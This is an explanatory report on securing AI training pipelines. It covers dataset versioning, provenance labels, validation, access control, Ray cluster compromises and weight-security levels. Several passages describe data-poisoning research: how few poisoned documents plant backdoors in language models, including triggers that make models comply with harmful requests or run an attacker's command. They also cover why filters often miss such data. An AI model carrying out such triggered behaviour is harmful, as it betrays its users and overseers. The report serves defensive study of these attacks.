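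Suppose version 7 of the company's transcript dataset contains 50,000 conversations. An engineer removes 1,200 duplicates and signs version 8, which should contain 48,800. If it contains 49,000, either the engineer made a mistake or someone added 200 conversations. Staff need the old version and a record of the change to notice the discrepancy. Comparing counts would not reveal that an attacker had replaced 200 conversations, so the company should also compare the digests of individual conversations between versions.

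The NSA wants operators to verify the database's certificate each time a training run uses the database. If the check fails, they should abort the run and audit the whole database. This is a strict way to fail closed, but a company that retrains monthly can probably accept the delay.

An append-only record can conflict with the need to delete data, for instance when a customer asks the company to erase a conversation. The NSA acknowledges that operators may need to delete older material. The company could delete the conversation and keep an entry recording that it removed one item, when it did so, and who approved it.

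A signed dataset version does not by itself reveal where each item came from. For that, the company needs a source label, a short record attached to every item. The NSA does not use this term, but its advice on tracking provenance and protecting metadata (information about the data, such as how someone collected it) leads to much the same thing. A label for a scraped page could look like this:

| Field | Example |
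|---|---|
| Source | The page's full web address |
| Time of download | 3 September 2026, 14:10 |
| Digest of the original file | Computed before any program parsed it |
| Extraction program | Name and version |
| Later changes | Two phone numbers removed in version 8 |

Suppose the company learns in October that one of its approved domains changed hands on 1 August. The domain supplied 310 pages, and the labels show that the company downloaded 45 of them after that date. Staff can remove those 45 and find out which model versions were trained on them. Without labels, they would have to search the whole dataset for text that might have come from that site.

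The company's own collection program should write the labels, because a dishonest supplier could write false ones. Data preparation must also preserve the labels. If the same paragraph appears on three sites and the company keeps one copy, its label should list all three sites. Otherwise staff may later delete the paragraph because one site was compromised, even though the other two had published it independently.

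### What a supplier can certify

The NSA advises data users to strongly consider requiring dataset and model suppliers to formally certify that their systems are free from *known* compromised data. A supplier can honestly certify this after checking its data against a list of domains and files that others have reported as compromised. But the certificate covers only the compromises that were on the list at the time.

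The contractor from the earlier example, whose employee added 200 invented conversations, could sign such a certificate in good faith. Relying on these certificates also discourages inspection, because a supplier that never checks its data can certify that it knows of no compromise as easily as one that checked carefully and found none.

In the same guidance, the NSA also asks that curators be able to certify, to the best of their ability, that a dataset contains no malicious or inaccurate material when it is published. Nobody could establish this for five billion web images, and the NSA calls filtering at that scale "a best-effort endeavor". If the dataset is a list of web addresses, certification also means little without digests, because the content could change the next day.

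A supplier can more usefully certify facts about its own work. The help-desk contractor could state which system it exported the transcripts from, who could edit them, how it inspected them, and how many planted conversations that inspection found in a test. The NSA similarly says that curators and model developers should ideally attest to their filtering methods and provide evidence such as test results. The company could then judge whether the inspection was good enough and hold the contractor responsible for any false statement.

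The developer of a free open-weight model has less reason to cooperate, because the company pays it nothing. The NSA advises caution about using a model without assurances about its training data. The company may have to choose between models partly by how much their developers disclose, and rely on testing for what they don't disclose.

### Proving that data came from an approved source

Training data sometimes arrives through someone who could have altered it. *Props for Machine-Learning Security* (Juels and Koushanfar, 2024) gives the example of a patient who offers her hospital record to a company that trains a diagnostic model. If she downloads the record and sends it as a PDF, the company cannot tell whether she edited it.

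Alice's encrypted connection to the hospital's website assures her that the record came from the hospital, but she cannot use it to prove this to anyone else. The connection relies on a secret key that she and the hospital share, so she could have produced a convincing fake record herself. The hospital could solve this by signing its records, but most sites do not sign the data they serve.

Juels and Koushanfar's alternative, which they call protected pipelines or Props, requires no change to the hospital's website. It uses an oracle, a system originally built to supply blockchain programs with outside data and prove which site the data came from. Allen, Anchuri and colleagues (2026), in *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto*, a survey that Juels co-edited, describe three ways to build one. They all keep Alice from forging the hospital's reply:

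- A program in a protected area of a processor fetches the record for Alice, and the hardware vouches for which program ran. This suits large computations best, but the company has to trust the chip's manufacturer, and researchers have repeatedly broken such protections.
- Alice and the oracle set up the connection together, so that neither holds the whole key until Alice has committed to the reply she received. This needs no special hardware, but it is slow and best suited to simple statements, such as that Alice is over 18.
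- Alice's connection runs through the oracle, which can see that the encrypted reply came from the hospital. This is faster, but an attacker who can reroute internet traffic may be able to defeat it.

Alice can also remove her name and address before sending the record. The proof then shows that the company received the output of a particular filter applied to an authentic record. The company can decide which filters to accept, and this choice affects security as well as privacy, because a filter that let Alice delete any sentence could change a diagnosis.

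In the running example, the company could ask for proof that each transcript came directly from the help-desk software's website, which would stop the bribed employee from adding invented conversations to the exported file. But the employee could still have a friend open 200 support tickets, then answer them without any identity check and export the transcripts, which would all be authentic.

Allen and colleagues acknowledge that an oracle can prove that a weather report came from a particular website but not that it is raining, and that a trusted site such as a social network can carry posts written by an attacker. They argue that a trustworthy source is often good evidence of trustworthy data. This argument seems reasonable for a hospital record, which the patient cannot easily change, but much weaker for Wikipedia, because proof that a frontrunning edit came from Wikipedia would be valid.

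Split-view poisoning could also pass a proof-of-source check, because the proof identifies a domain name, not the person who owns it. Carlini and colleagues easily obtained valid security certificates for the expired domains they bought, and an attacker who did the same could supply valid proofs. The company still needs digests or its own stored copies for any source whose domain might lapse.

The proofs also do not show what data people left out. If an attacker persuaded only recovered patients to take part, every record could be authentic and the model would still underestimate how severe the disease is.

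Allen and colleagues say it is an open research question how to measure how much authenticated sources limit data poisoning. They expect the answer to depend on the application, because what an attacker can change depends on the site that supplies the data. Companies have built commercial oracle services, but Allen and colleagues still describe the security properties of the full Props design as theoretical. Protected hardware can also slow training considerably when a run uses a lot of data. A company with one contractor would probably find it simpler to export the transcripts directly from the help-desk software, using an account the contractor does not control. Props make more sense when the data comes from thousands of individuals whose accounts the company has no right to access.

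## Checking what the data contains before training

Before a training run starts, the company knows from its digests and source labels that the files are the ones it collected, but it still has to examine their contents. Automatic checks can find broken files and unusual batches, but they rarely find text that an attacker has written to look normal. Methods designed to find such text are slower and much less reliable.

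### Types, ranges and missing values

A schema is a description of what each record should look like. A program can compare every record with it and reject those that break a rule. For the support transcripts, the schema might contain these rules:

| Field | Rule |
|---|---|
| Conversation number | Text, never missing, no repeats |
| Date | Within the past two years |
| Channel | One of "chat", "email" or "phone" |
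| Customer's rating | A whole number from 1 to 5, missing in at most 60% of records |
| Messages | Between 2 and 200, with at least one from each side |

Software errors break these rules more often than attackers do. If the help-desk software switched from a five-point to a ten-point rating scale, the company might select conversations rated 5 as good examples, although the customers had meant a middling score. Training would run normally on the wrong examples. *Data Validation for Machine Learning*, in which Google described its own checking system in 2019, lists the tendency of pipelines to "soldier on" despite such errors among the main difficulties. Another is skew between training and serving, where the model learns from data that differs from what it later receives. The company might, for example, delete phone numbers from its training transcripts but leave them in customers' live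 messages.

Hundreds of product teams at Google used the system to check several petabytes of data a day. A related open-source library, TensorFlow Data Validation, detects missing fields, out-of-range values and fields of the wrong type, and has a viewer for examining each anomaly, according to TensorFlow. In late 2025 the library's documentation still referred readers to the 2019 paper for some of its techniques.

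In language-model training data, though, a schema mostly covers the fields around the text. A conversation where the agent gives a stranger someone's home address can satisfy every rule in the table.

### Comparing a batch with earlier data

Every record in a batch can be valid while the batch as a whole is strange. To detect this, the company can sort conversations into topics and compare each topic's share with its share in a reference set that staff have reviewed. If *p*ᵢ is the share of topic *i* in the reference set and *q*ᵢ its share in the new batch, the largest-difference distance is

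*d*(*p*, *q*) = maxᵢ |*p*ᵢ − *q*ᵢ|

| Topic | Reference set | New batch | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Billing | 0.40 | 0.31 | 0.09 |
| Device set-up | 0.30 | 0.24 | 0.06 |
| Account access | 0.20 | 0.36 | 0.16 |
| Other | 0.10 | 0.09 | 0.01 |

The distance here is 0.16. If the distance never exceeded 0.06 in an ordinary month over the past year, the company could set its alarm at 0.10, and this batch would trigger it. The gate should then hold the batch while someone finds out whether customers had trouble logging in that month, whether the program that assigns topics broke, or whether somebody added conversations.

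This distance is easy to interpret, because 0.16 means that one topic's share moved by 16 percentage points. But it is insensitive to changes in rare topics. A topic that grows from 0.1% to 1% of conversations becomes ten times as common but adds only 0.009 to the distance, so the company should also watch for large relative changes.

Poisoning a small fraction of a batch cannot change the distance much. Let *ε* be the poisoned fraction of the batch, and *r*ᵢ the share of topic *i* among the poisoned items. If the rest of the batch matches the reference set, then *q*ᵢ = (1 − *ε*)*p*ᵢ + *εr*ᵢ, so the difference *q*ᵢ − *p*ᵢ is *ε*(*r*ᵢ − *p*ᵢ), which is at most *ε*.

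In the earlier example, a bribed employee of the help-desk contractor added 200 invented conversations to a file of 50,000, so *ε* is 0.004. If all 200 concern account access, the distance is 0.004 × 0.8 = 0.0032, about a thirtieth of the alarm level. Lowering the alarm level to 0.003 would not help much, because two untampered samples of 50,000 conversations typically differ by about that much in the share of their largest topic by chance.

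Larger datasets make the problem worse. If an attacker gets 250 documents into a set of 10 million, those documents make up 0.0025% of it. Even if each one is ten times as long as the usual 1,000 words, the average length rises by only 0.225 words (9,000 × 0.000025).

### How few poisoned examples are enough

Earlier research on poisoning generally assumed that an attacker must control a fixed percentage of the training data, such as 0.1%. *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, 2025) tested whether a fixed number of documents could be enough. The team, which included researchers from the UK AI Security Institute, Anthropic and the Alan Turing Institute, trained 72 language models from scratch, with between 600 million and 13 billion parameters (weights). Half of the models were trained on about 20 tokens per parameter, so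 the larger models were given more clean text. The other half, which were all of the two smallest sizes, were trained on half or twice as many tokens per parameter.

The researchers tried to make models produce gibberish whenever they saw a trigger phrase. They scattered 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents at random through each training set. Each poisoned document had up to 1,000 characters of ordinary text, then the trigger phrase, then several hundred random tokens. The researchers tested each model on 300 prompts with and without the trigger and compared the perplexity of its output, a measure of how unpredictable text is. Text was already visibly worse when perplexity rose by 50.

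The attack failed with 100 poisoned documents but worked at every model size with 250, raising perplexity by more than 200. Those 250 documents contained about 420,000 tokens, or 0.00016% of the largest models' training data. If the attack had required 0.1% of that data, the attacker would have had to plant about 155,000 documents of the same length. Souly and colleagues point out that larger models also learn from fewer examples, which may offset the larger amount of clean text they train on.

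They again found that the number of poisoned examples mattered much more than their percentage when they trained an existing 6.9-billion-parameter model to switch from English to German after a trigger. Further training on clean text slowly weakened this backdoor.

Teaching a model to produce gibberish is simple, and not very useful to most attackers. Anthropic says it is unclear whether the study's result holds for larger models or for more complex behaviour, such as bypassing safety rules, which earlier work found harder to plant. The study also did not test whether the backdoors survive the later training that turns a raw model into an assistant. Anthropic adds that getting any text into a developer's dataset is harder for attackers than writing enough of it.

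In a follow-up, *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026) tested a more dangerous behaviour and included the later training. They trained models of up to 4 billion parameters on 100 billion tokens of partly poisoned web text, then used only clean data to turn each one into an agent that carries out tasks by typing commands on a computer. The backdoor was meant to make the agent download and run the attacker's program.

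When 0.1% of the web text was poisoned, the largest model ran the attacker's command at least once in 32 attempts on 92.7% of prompts. The trigger in that test was a file path containing the word "anthropic", which could appear in a user's request without the attacker's help. A rare string of symbols used as the trigger worked on only 10.5% of prompts. On ordinary benchmarks, the poisoned models scored within one point of clean ones.

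Hu and colleagues also tried the rare string with only 2,500 poisoned documents, which together contained about as much text as the 250 in the gibberish attack. They did a single training run, and the attack worked on 1.4% of prompts. More complex behaviour therefore probably needs more poisoned text, although they did not test the more effective trigger with so few documents.

### Smaller numbers for fine-tuning

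The evidence is more worrying for fine-tuning an existing model, as the company in the running example does. Souly and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and GPT-3.5 Turbo to comply with harmful requests only when a trigger was present. Increasing the clean examples from 1,000 to 100,000 made little difference to the attack. aggregoctt's *AI models can acquire backdoors from surprisingly few malicious documents*, a reposted news article, reports that with GPT-3.5 Turbo the attack succeeded over 80% of the time using between 50 and 90 poisoned examples.

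*Sequential Data Poisoning in LLM Post-Training* (2026) reports a similar number for a training set of 24,500 examples, of which 4,500 taught the model to refuse harmful requests. Poisoning 2% of those refusals, or 90 examples, made the model comply with more than 90% of harmful requests that contained the trigger. Without the trigger, it almost never complied. The bribed employee's 200 conversations similarly teach the model to make an exception to a safety rule only when the customer mentions a blue folder. The company could reasonably assume that 200 are enough.

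An attacker might need even fewer poisoned examples. In July 2026, Digital Trends described an experiment by Katie Paxton-Fear, a cybersecurity lecturer at Manchester Metropolitan University who also works for the security company Semgrep. She first fine-tuned an open-weight model so that it changed its JavaScript coding conventions even when told not to. She then planted a backdoor, and after ten poisoned examples the model reliably wrote code with a flaw that lets an attacker run commands on someone else's machine. The work took about an hour and cost less than $100, and larger models were easier to compromise than smaller ones.

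Digital Trends does not say how many clean examples Paxton-Fear used or how often the attack succeeded, so ten poisoned examples should not be treated as a threshold. She also controlled the fine-tuning herself, so nobody was screening the data. In *Non-omniscient backdoor injection with one poison sample*, Peinemann, Arnold and colleagues (2025) prove that one poisoned example can be enough for linear models and two-layer neural networks. Language models are far more complicated, so the proof does not apply to them directly.

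### What filters catch and what they wrongly reject

If ten poisoned examples were enough for the attack to work, a filter would have to remove more than 95% of the employee's 200 conversations to stop it. If the attacker expected a filter and submitted 2,000 conversations, the filter would have to remove more than 99.5%. Hu and colleagues also conclude that filters need near-perfect recall, meaning they must find almost every poisoned item.

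Filters also reject clean data, and a company can choose roughly how much. *Cordyceps* (2026) describes a filter that deletes each word of a sentence in turn and measures how much more predictable the sentence becomes. Deleting a trigger word that does not belong in the sentence causes a large increase. The researchers set the threshold at the value that 95% of 500 clean samples scored below, so the filter should wrongly flag about 5% of clean text.

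At a 5% false-rejection rate, the filter would flag about 2,490 clean conversations among the company's 50,000 transcripts. Even if it also found all 200 poisoned ones, only one flagged conversation in 13 would be poisoned. For 250 poisoned documents among 10 million, the figure would be one in 2,000. The company could discard 5% of its scraped pages without reading them, although it would lose a larger share of the text in unusual dialects or on rare subjects. Discarding 5% of the transcripts would be harder to justify because it has fewer of them, and the filter would probably miss "blue folder" anyway because the phrase fits naturally into a customer's message.

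Many filters look for outliers, examples that differ from the rest of the data. *The Privacy Fallacy of Crowdsourced Fine-Tuning* (2026) tested three outlier detectors on a fine-tuning dataset that an attacker had poisoned to extract private data. The researchers ran each detector on the instructions, the responses, and both together, and they also asked a language model to judge each example's relevance, safety and respect for privacy. Most configurations found no poisoned examples, because the poison looked like ordinary, on-topic text and contained nothing harmful.

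Another approach is to monitor training and remove the examples that are hardest for the model to learn. *Poison Once, Refuse Forever* (2025) tested this on 10,000 examples, 1% of them poisoned to make a model refuse certain requests. Discarding the hardest half of the data removed only 48% of the poisoned examples, about as many as discarding half at random would have. According to the paper, refusing is easy to learn, so the poisoned examples did not stand out. This was a side test, because the paper studies attackers who distribute an already poisoned model component, but a data filter would face the same difficulty.

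The best result comes from *GradSentry* (2026), a filter that computes each example's gradient (the change the example would make to the model's weights) and measures how that change is distributed. Using the model's output layer, the filter found every poisoned example, and about 99.6% of the examples it flagged were poisoned. Using some other layers, it also found every poisoned example but flagged nine clean examples for each poisoned one. The researchers tried eleven parts of the network, and only two gave good results. A company that does not know what attack it faces could not be sure the output layer would still be the right choice.

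*TraceGuard* (2026) screens images and captions by looking for patterns shared by a group of examples, since it takes several poisoned examples together to influence the model. It determines how much to remove without being given the amount of poisoned data. In 19 attack configurations, it suppressed a variety of attacks and kept considerably more clean data than some competing filters. But it can remove harmless examples from a dataset that contains no poison, and most batches a company receives probably contain none. The paper lists attackers who adapt to the filter as an unsolved problem.

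Tests against such attackers are hard to interpret. *Localize-and-Detect* (2026), which audits fine-tuned models instead of their data, tested twelve poisoned models made by an attacker who had some knowledge of its detector but did not know the final detection rule. In ten of the models, the attacker's changes weakened the backdoor so much that it worked less than 60% of the time. The audit caught the two attacks that were still effective, one of them by a narrow margin. The paper says that these results do not show resistance to such an attacker.

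### Grouping by source and by phrase

Poisoned data that is hard to notice in the whole dataset may be obvious in one part of it. Suppose the contractor has 100 employees who handle 500 conversations each, and they normally forget the identity check in 1% of them. If 200 of the bribed employee's 500 conversations are invented and omit the check, the share without a check rises from 1% to about 41% for that employee, but only to about 1.4% overall, which reviewers may miss.

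The company can run the same comparison for each website, customer account and upload date, using the source labels it already keeps. Dividing the data also increases false alarms, because small groups vary more by chance. For example, an employee with ten conversations and two missed checks is already at 20%. The company could require a minimum number of cases before it raises an alarm, but an attacker could then spread the invented conversations across several employees' accounts. This would be harder than bribing one person if employees cannot post under each other's names.

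Searching for near-duplicates can reveal poisoned documents that an attacker produced from a template, but an attacker can easily evade this search by using a language model to vary the documents. Hu and colleagues combined 10,000 technical topics with up to 50 styles, such as forum answers and manual pages, so that their poisoned documents would differ from one another. Some of these documents stated the malicious rule in ordinary prose, as if it were a fact about the software.

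Every document still had to contain the attacker's command and web address. Counting rare strings that appear in many otherwise unrelated documents might therefore find them. It would also find the installation commands of popular software, so someone would have to separate the two. For the transcripts, the company could list phrases that nearly always occur with a missing identity check. "Blue folder" would rank high if honest customers seldom used it.

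### Measuring what a suspect batch does to the model

When the text itself looks harmless, the company can examine its effect on the model. An influence estimate predicts how much one training example changes the model's behaviour on another piece of text. Let *L*(*z*) be the model's error on training example *z*, ∇*L*(*z*) its gradient, and *η* the size of a training step. One step on *z* changes the weights by −*η*∇*L*(*z*). To a first approximation, the error on another text *t* then changes by

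Δ*L*(*t*) ≈ −*η* ∇*L*(*t*) · ∇*L*(*z*)

A large negative value means that training on *z* makes the model more likely to produce *t*. Staff could set *t* to a reply that gives away account details, compute the estimate for all 50,000 transcripts and read the transcripts with the strongest effect. This needs roughly as much computation as one pass through the training set. The estimate holds only for small steps, and staff have to think of the bad reply first. If they looked only for abusive language, the invented conversations might not rank near the top.

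A more direct test is to fine-tune one copy of the model with the suspect batch and another without it, then compare their answers. Judging by Paxton-Fear's costs, a small company could probably afford this for a modest model. The company should repeat each run with the examples in a different random order, because even two runs on identical data produce somewhat different models. Afterwards, it should delete the test models or at least keep them out of the registry.

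This comparison works well for damage that appears in ordinary conversations, such as a general decline in identity checks, but badly for backdoors. In Souly and colleagues' fine-tuning experiments, poisoned models behaved normally when the trigger was absent, even if the prompt contained a similar phrase. Staff can improve the comparison by adding the suspicious phrases from the earlier search to the test questions.

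### Data that returns from customers

Logged conversations, ratings and the model's own replies also count as outside data, so the company should collect them in a staging store that the training program has no permission to read. It should screen each batch before copying it into the training store.

Staging gives the company time to find bad data, though it does not detect any by itself. If logs wait there for 30 days and the fraud team closes a group of fake accounts in the meantime, staff can delete those accounts' conversations before any model learns from them. Keeping each batch separate also lets the company train with and without it.

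Limiting how many conversations each account can contribute is still useful, but the fine-tuning results show that the limit has to be strict. With the earlier limit of five conversations per account each month, an attacker with 20 accounts could plant 100 a month, more than the 90 that were enough in *Sequential Data Poisoning in LLM Post-Training*. If the company keeps old logs in its training set, the total reaches 1,200 after a year.

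A lifetime limit of one conversation per account would reduce this to 20. If the company then trained on a random quarter of the accepted conversations, about five of the 20 would remain on average. The company would also lose three-quarters of the honest conversations, but it could replace them with transcripts that staff have reviewed. Adding reviewed transcripts without removing any logs would help much less, because extra clean data hardly weakened the attack in Souly and colleagues' experiments.

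Ratings need a limit as well. *Sequential Data Poisoning in LLM Post-Training* describes an attack that reverses a rater's choice between two replies, so that the model learns to prefer the worse one. In the support service, the owner of 20 accounts could similarly give top ratings to every reply that skips the identity check. The company could require ratings from several established customers before a type of reply counts as good, or use ratings only to decide which conversations staff read.

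Training on the model's logged replies can also restore a backdoor that the company thought it had removed. Suppose an approved model turns out to have the blue-folder backdoor, and the company retrains from a clean copy of the open-weight model without the invented transcripts. If attackers used the backdoor while the old model was in service, the logs contain genuine conversations in which it gave out account details, and training on them could plant the backdoor again. The company should therefore record which version of the model wrote each logged reply, so that staff can exclude everything a compromised version produced.

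## Access control for training data, code, compute and checkpoints

Screening transcripts protects the model only if nobody can write unscreened data to the training store. The NSA tells organisations to secure data against insiders and network attackers from the moment they take it in. The training code, checkpoints and machines need the same protection, because someone who can change any of them can change the model without touching the data.

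### Who and what needs access

In the running example, a data team collects documents, a dozen researchers write training code, and two release engineers approve models. Programs do most of the daily work. A nightly job scrapes pages, a build system turns source code into the software other machines run, a training job reads the dataset and writes checkpoints, and an evaluation service scores the checkpoints.

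OpenSSF lists the roles that work at each stage of a pipeline, and it puts the machine-learning engineer at integration, deployment, retraining, serving and monitoring. The list is probably a fair description of who does the work, but a company that turned it directly into permissions would let one person retrain a model and put it into service alone.

Each person and program needs its own identity, a credential that shows other systems who is making a request. If the nightly scraper and the training job shared an account, that account would need the permissions of both, and nobody could tell from the logs which of them had changed a file. Separate identities make it possible to give each person or program only the permissions its task needs, a practice called least privilege.

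Credentials for programs should also expire soon after the task ends. If a credential is valid for a year and an attacker is equally likely to steal it on any day, the stolen credential will work for another six months on average. For a credential that is valid only for a 12-hour training run, the average is six hours. Short lifetimes do little against an attacker who acts immediately, but they make old credentials in forgotten files and logs harmless.

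AI agents that write code and launch training runs also need their own identities. If a coding agent works under a researcher's account and follows hidden instructions in a scraped page, whoever wrote the page can use all of that researcher's permissions. A job that the agent launches should have no permissions that the agent lacks, because otherwise the agent could read restricted transcripts by writing a job that prints them.

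*SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026) is a draft for companies whose models might attract state attackers. It lets AI models write and run experiments, even with code that people have not fully reviewed, but only in confined environments with limited privileges, away from the systems with direct access to the most valuable weights. The draft treats misaligned or compromised models as a kind of insider threat, although it does not yet include measures specific to them.

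### A permission table for the support model

The company can write down what each identity may do. In the table below, "add" means permission to create new files but not to change or delete existing ones, and a dash means no access.

| Identity | Raw data | Approved data | Training code | Checkpoints | Evaluation sets | Signing keys | Registry |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Collector | Add | — | — | — | — | — | — |
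| Training job | — | Read | Read | Read, add | — | — | — |
| Evaluator | — | — | — | Read | Read | Use report key | Add reports |
| Release approver | — | — | — | — | Read | Use release key | Read, approve |
| Serving process | — | — | — | — | — | — | Read |

Other identities write the files that these five only read. An inspection job copies data and the open-weight model into the approved store, researchers write the training code, and a test team writes the evaluation sets. A promotion program copies a checkpoint into the registry as an unapproved version if the checkpoint's digest matches the one in the evaluation report.

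Two rules follow from the table: no identity approves what it can write, and training jobs cannot change the tests that judge them.

The approval rule protects the gate between the training cluster and the registry, because a researcher who could both write and approve checkpoints could bypass it. For the same reason, the release approver can mark a version as approved but cannot change its files.

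The rule about tests stops a training job from making them easier. The job cannot read the evaluation sets either, because a model trained on the test questions could pass by remembering the answers. The evaluator can read checkpoints but not alter them, and it signs its reports with a key that the training job cannot use. (A later section explains why test results that the training team signs itself are weak evidence.)

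A table of direct permissions can omit indirect ones. Anyone who can change the code that a program runs effectively has that program's permissions as well as their own. A researcher who edits the training code can read the approved data, even without direct access to it. If the scoring script is in the same code repository, the researcher can also edit it to make every checkpoint pass. The company should keep the script in a separate repository that only the test team can change, and have a second researcher review changes to the training code.

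The build system is a more serious case because it supplies software to all five identities. Anyone who controls it effectively has every permission in the table, so very few people should be able to change it.

Permissions on the data also have to carry over to the model, because a model can repeat its training text. *Enterprise AI Must Enforce Participant-Aware Access Control* (2025) proposes that a company give a fine-tuned model to a user only if that user may read every document in its training data. If *R*(*d*) is the set of people who may read document *d*, the permitted users of a model trained on dataset *D* are

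*U* = ⋂ *R*(*d*), taken over all *d* in *D*

For the support model, this set contains no customers, because no customer may read everyone else's transcripts. The company could satisfy the rule by removing everything confidential from the transcripts before training, but redaction programs miss some details, so it would have to accept some risk or train on fewer transcripts. The rule also applies to employees, so a researcher who isn't allowed to read the transcripts should not be able to download a checkpoint trained on them. The NSA similarly advises classifying an AI system's output at the same level as its input data.

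### Roles, approvals and write-once storage

With role-based permissions, an administrator gives permissions to a role such as "evaluator" and then assigns people or programs to it. When a researcher joins the release team, the administrator changes one assignment instead of dozens of permissions. The administrator also has to remove the researcher's old role, because someone with both roles could write a checkpoint and approve it. Software can enforce this by preventing the same person from holding both roles.

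Some actions, such as approving a release or changing the data inspection rules, are risky enough to need two people. Suppose a company has 12 release engineers, and an attacker has a 1% chance of taking over each one's account in a given year. If any engineer can approve a release alone, the attacker has about an 11% chance of being able to approve one that year (1 − 0.99^12). If a release needs two engineers, the chance falls to about 0.6%.

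That calculation assumes that the accounts are compromised independently. An attacker who takes over the approval software gets both approvals, and a second engineer who approves everything without looking adds no protection. An AI agent should not count as one of the two people, because anyone who misled it could supply an approval. For the most valuable models, Thiergart and colleagues suggest enforcing two-person approval by splitting a cryptographic secret between people, so that neither can act alone.

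Write-once storage prevents files from being changed or deleted for a set period. It can keep a checkpoint unchanged between evaluation and promotion, and protect access logs from the people whose actions they record. However, anyone with permission to add files can still add a bad one. An attacker might also point a label such as "latest" at a different checkpoint, so programs should request files by digest. If the company keeps 20 checkpoints of 14 gigabytes from each monthly run, it needs about 3.4 terabytes of storage a year, which costs little compared with training.

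### Attacks on open Ray clusters

Ray is an open-source framework that spreads work such as training across many machines. According to Ray's *Security* page, anyone who can reach the network port of its job service can run arbitrary code on the cluster, so operators have to enforce security and isolation outside the cluster.

Many operators left their Ray clusters open to anyone on the internet. In March 2024, the security company Oligo reported that attackers were taking over these clusters through Ray's job service, which required no password. *ShadowRay 2.0* (Lumelsky and Elbaz, 2025) describes a new campaign by different attackers using the same opening. Ray's maintainers did not release a direct fix after the first campaign. They dispute that this is a vulnerability, because they never intended Ray to run on an open network.

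The attackers first sent out jobs that would make a machine contact a server they monitored, so they could see which clusters accepted their commands. They then used Ray's own scheduler to run their software on every machine in a cluster. Most of it mined cryptocurrency, and the attackers limited some of it to about 60% of the processors to avoid attention.

The attackers could also see the models, code and user requests on these machines, and they stole database passwords from the jobs' settings. One server had access to a shared drive with 240 gigabytes of source code, models and datasets. Lumelsky and Elbaz report no tampering with training data or weights, but the attackers probably had enough access to do it.

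Oligo counted more than 230,000 Ray servers exposed to the internet, up from a few thousand at the time of the first report. It confirmed only a portion of these as vulnerable or compromised, and some were honeypots, decoys set up to attract attackers. Oligo also sells protection against such attacks, so it has a commercial interest in the problem looking large.

A firewall rule blocking outside connections, or a login for the job service, would have closed this opening. Ray added token authentication in version 2.52, which lets a cluster require users and programs to present a secret before they connect. According to Ray's documentation, tokens are required by default for local clusters from version 2.59 and for all clusters from 2.61.

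Everyone who uses a Ray cluster shares one token, which does not expire. The token keeps strangers out but cannot be used to distinguish a training job from an evaluator. Operators who run Ray on Kubernetes, a system for managing programs across many machines, have better options. Anyscale, the company that develops Ray, says its Kubernetes software creates a separate token for each cluster or job. Ray 2.55 and later can also use Kubernetes' role-based permissions.

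A different flaw made even private Ray installations vulnerable. INCIBE's *CVE-2025-62593* (2025), an entry in the vulnerability database of Spain's national cybersecurity institute, reports that attackers could target developers running a version older than 2.52.0 if they visited a malicious website in Firefox or Safari. The attack works through the developer's browser, which can reach Ray from inside the private network, so a firewall that blocks outside connections does not stop it. On 17 August 2026, almost nine months after INCIBE published the entry, the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency listed the flaw as one that attackers were exploiting. The Next Web's *CISA orders a three-day patch* reports that federal agencies had until 20 August to update Ray or stop using it.

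The permission table would have limited the damage from both flaws. An attacker who submitted a job to the support company's cluster would get the training job's permissions. This would be serious, because the job can read every approved transcript and add a checkpoint. But the attacker could not approve that checkpoint or change the tests it has to pass.

### Isolating training jobs

A training job needs to reach the approved data, the training code and the checkpoint store. If the company downloads and checks all libraries beforehand, the job needs no internet connection, so the network can block all other traffic. A malicious library could still damage the checkpoint, but it would have trouble sending the transcripts to its author.

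Allowing outbound traffic to a few well-known websites gives much less protection than blocking it all. In the 2025 campaign, the compromised Ray clusters downloaded malicious software from GitLab and later from GitHub, two popular sites for sharing code. A company that let training jobs connect to GitHub would have let this software through.

Limiting the speed of outbound traffic can also make weights harder to steal. To prevent theft even if every other defence fails, Thiergart and colleagues require a physical limit on what can leave a weight enclave, an isolated area for systems with direct access to the most valuable weights. At an illustrative one megabit per second, copying out a one-terabyte model would take about 93 days, long enough for someone to notice.

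The support company would benefit much less, because at the same speed a thief could copy its 14-gigabyte model in about 31 hours. The original open-weight model is public, so if the company fine-tuned it by training a 50-megabyte add-on, the thief would need only the add-on, which would take less than seven minutes to copy. The transcripts would also be small enough to steal quickly, so the company should block outbound connections completely instead of slowing them.

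Jobs on the same cluster also need protection from one another. Ray can run several jobs at once but does not isolate them, and its documentation recommends separate clusters where isolation matters. An agent's experiments should therefore not share a cluster with the run that produces the next release.

Sharing accelerators, the chips that do most of the training computation, is also a risk. If nobody clears a chip's memory between jobs, the next job may be able to read what the previous job left. The machine that hosts the chip may also be able to read its memory. Thiergart and colleagues want accelerators that can deny access even to a host that an attacker has taken over. They say current commercial chips fall short, citing NVIDIA's Blackwell, whose memory isolation depends on a protected area in the host's main processor. A small company cannot change the chips' design, but it can rent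 whole machines for the release run and wipe them afterwards.

### Security levels for model weights

How much access control a company needs depends on who might attack it. *Securing AI Model Weights*, a 2024 report by Nevo, Karpur and colleagues for RAND, defined five security levels, SL1 to SL5, for protecting weights from theft. Irregular, a company whose chief executive co-wrote the report, says in a summary of the same title that the report identified 38 distinct ways to attack and estimated which groups could carry out each one.

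*Security*, a talk on the FAR.AI website, explains the scale by the attackers a company can defend itself against. A company at SL1 can stop only amateurs. SL3 covers more advanced criminal groups and insiders, and SL5 is for a company that a state has made a priority target. The speaker also mentions that researchers sometimes keep weights on their laptops, where a training cluster's controls would not protect them.

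Later work has concentrated on SL5. In *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5*, a 2025 proposal published by IFP, Nevo called for a national effort to reach it. The March 2026 draft by Thiergart and colleagues sets out requirements for part of the level, starting with things that take years to prepare, such as buildings and chips. They want leading AI companies to be able to reach SL5 by 2028 or 2029, within six months of deciding to do so. They are unsure whether private companies can vet their employees well enough without government help.

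RAND's *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (July 2026) extends the approach from weights to the techniques behind AI systems. It identifies 44 ways to steal these techniques and proposes five corresponding security levels. Techniques are harder to protect than weights because an employee can reveal some of them in a short conversation.

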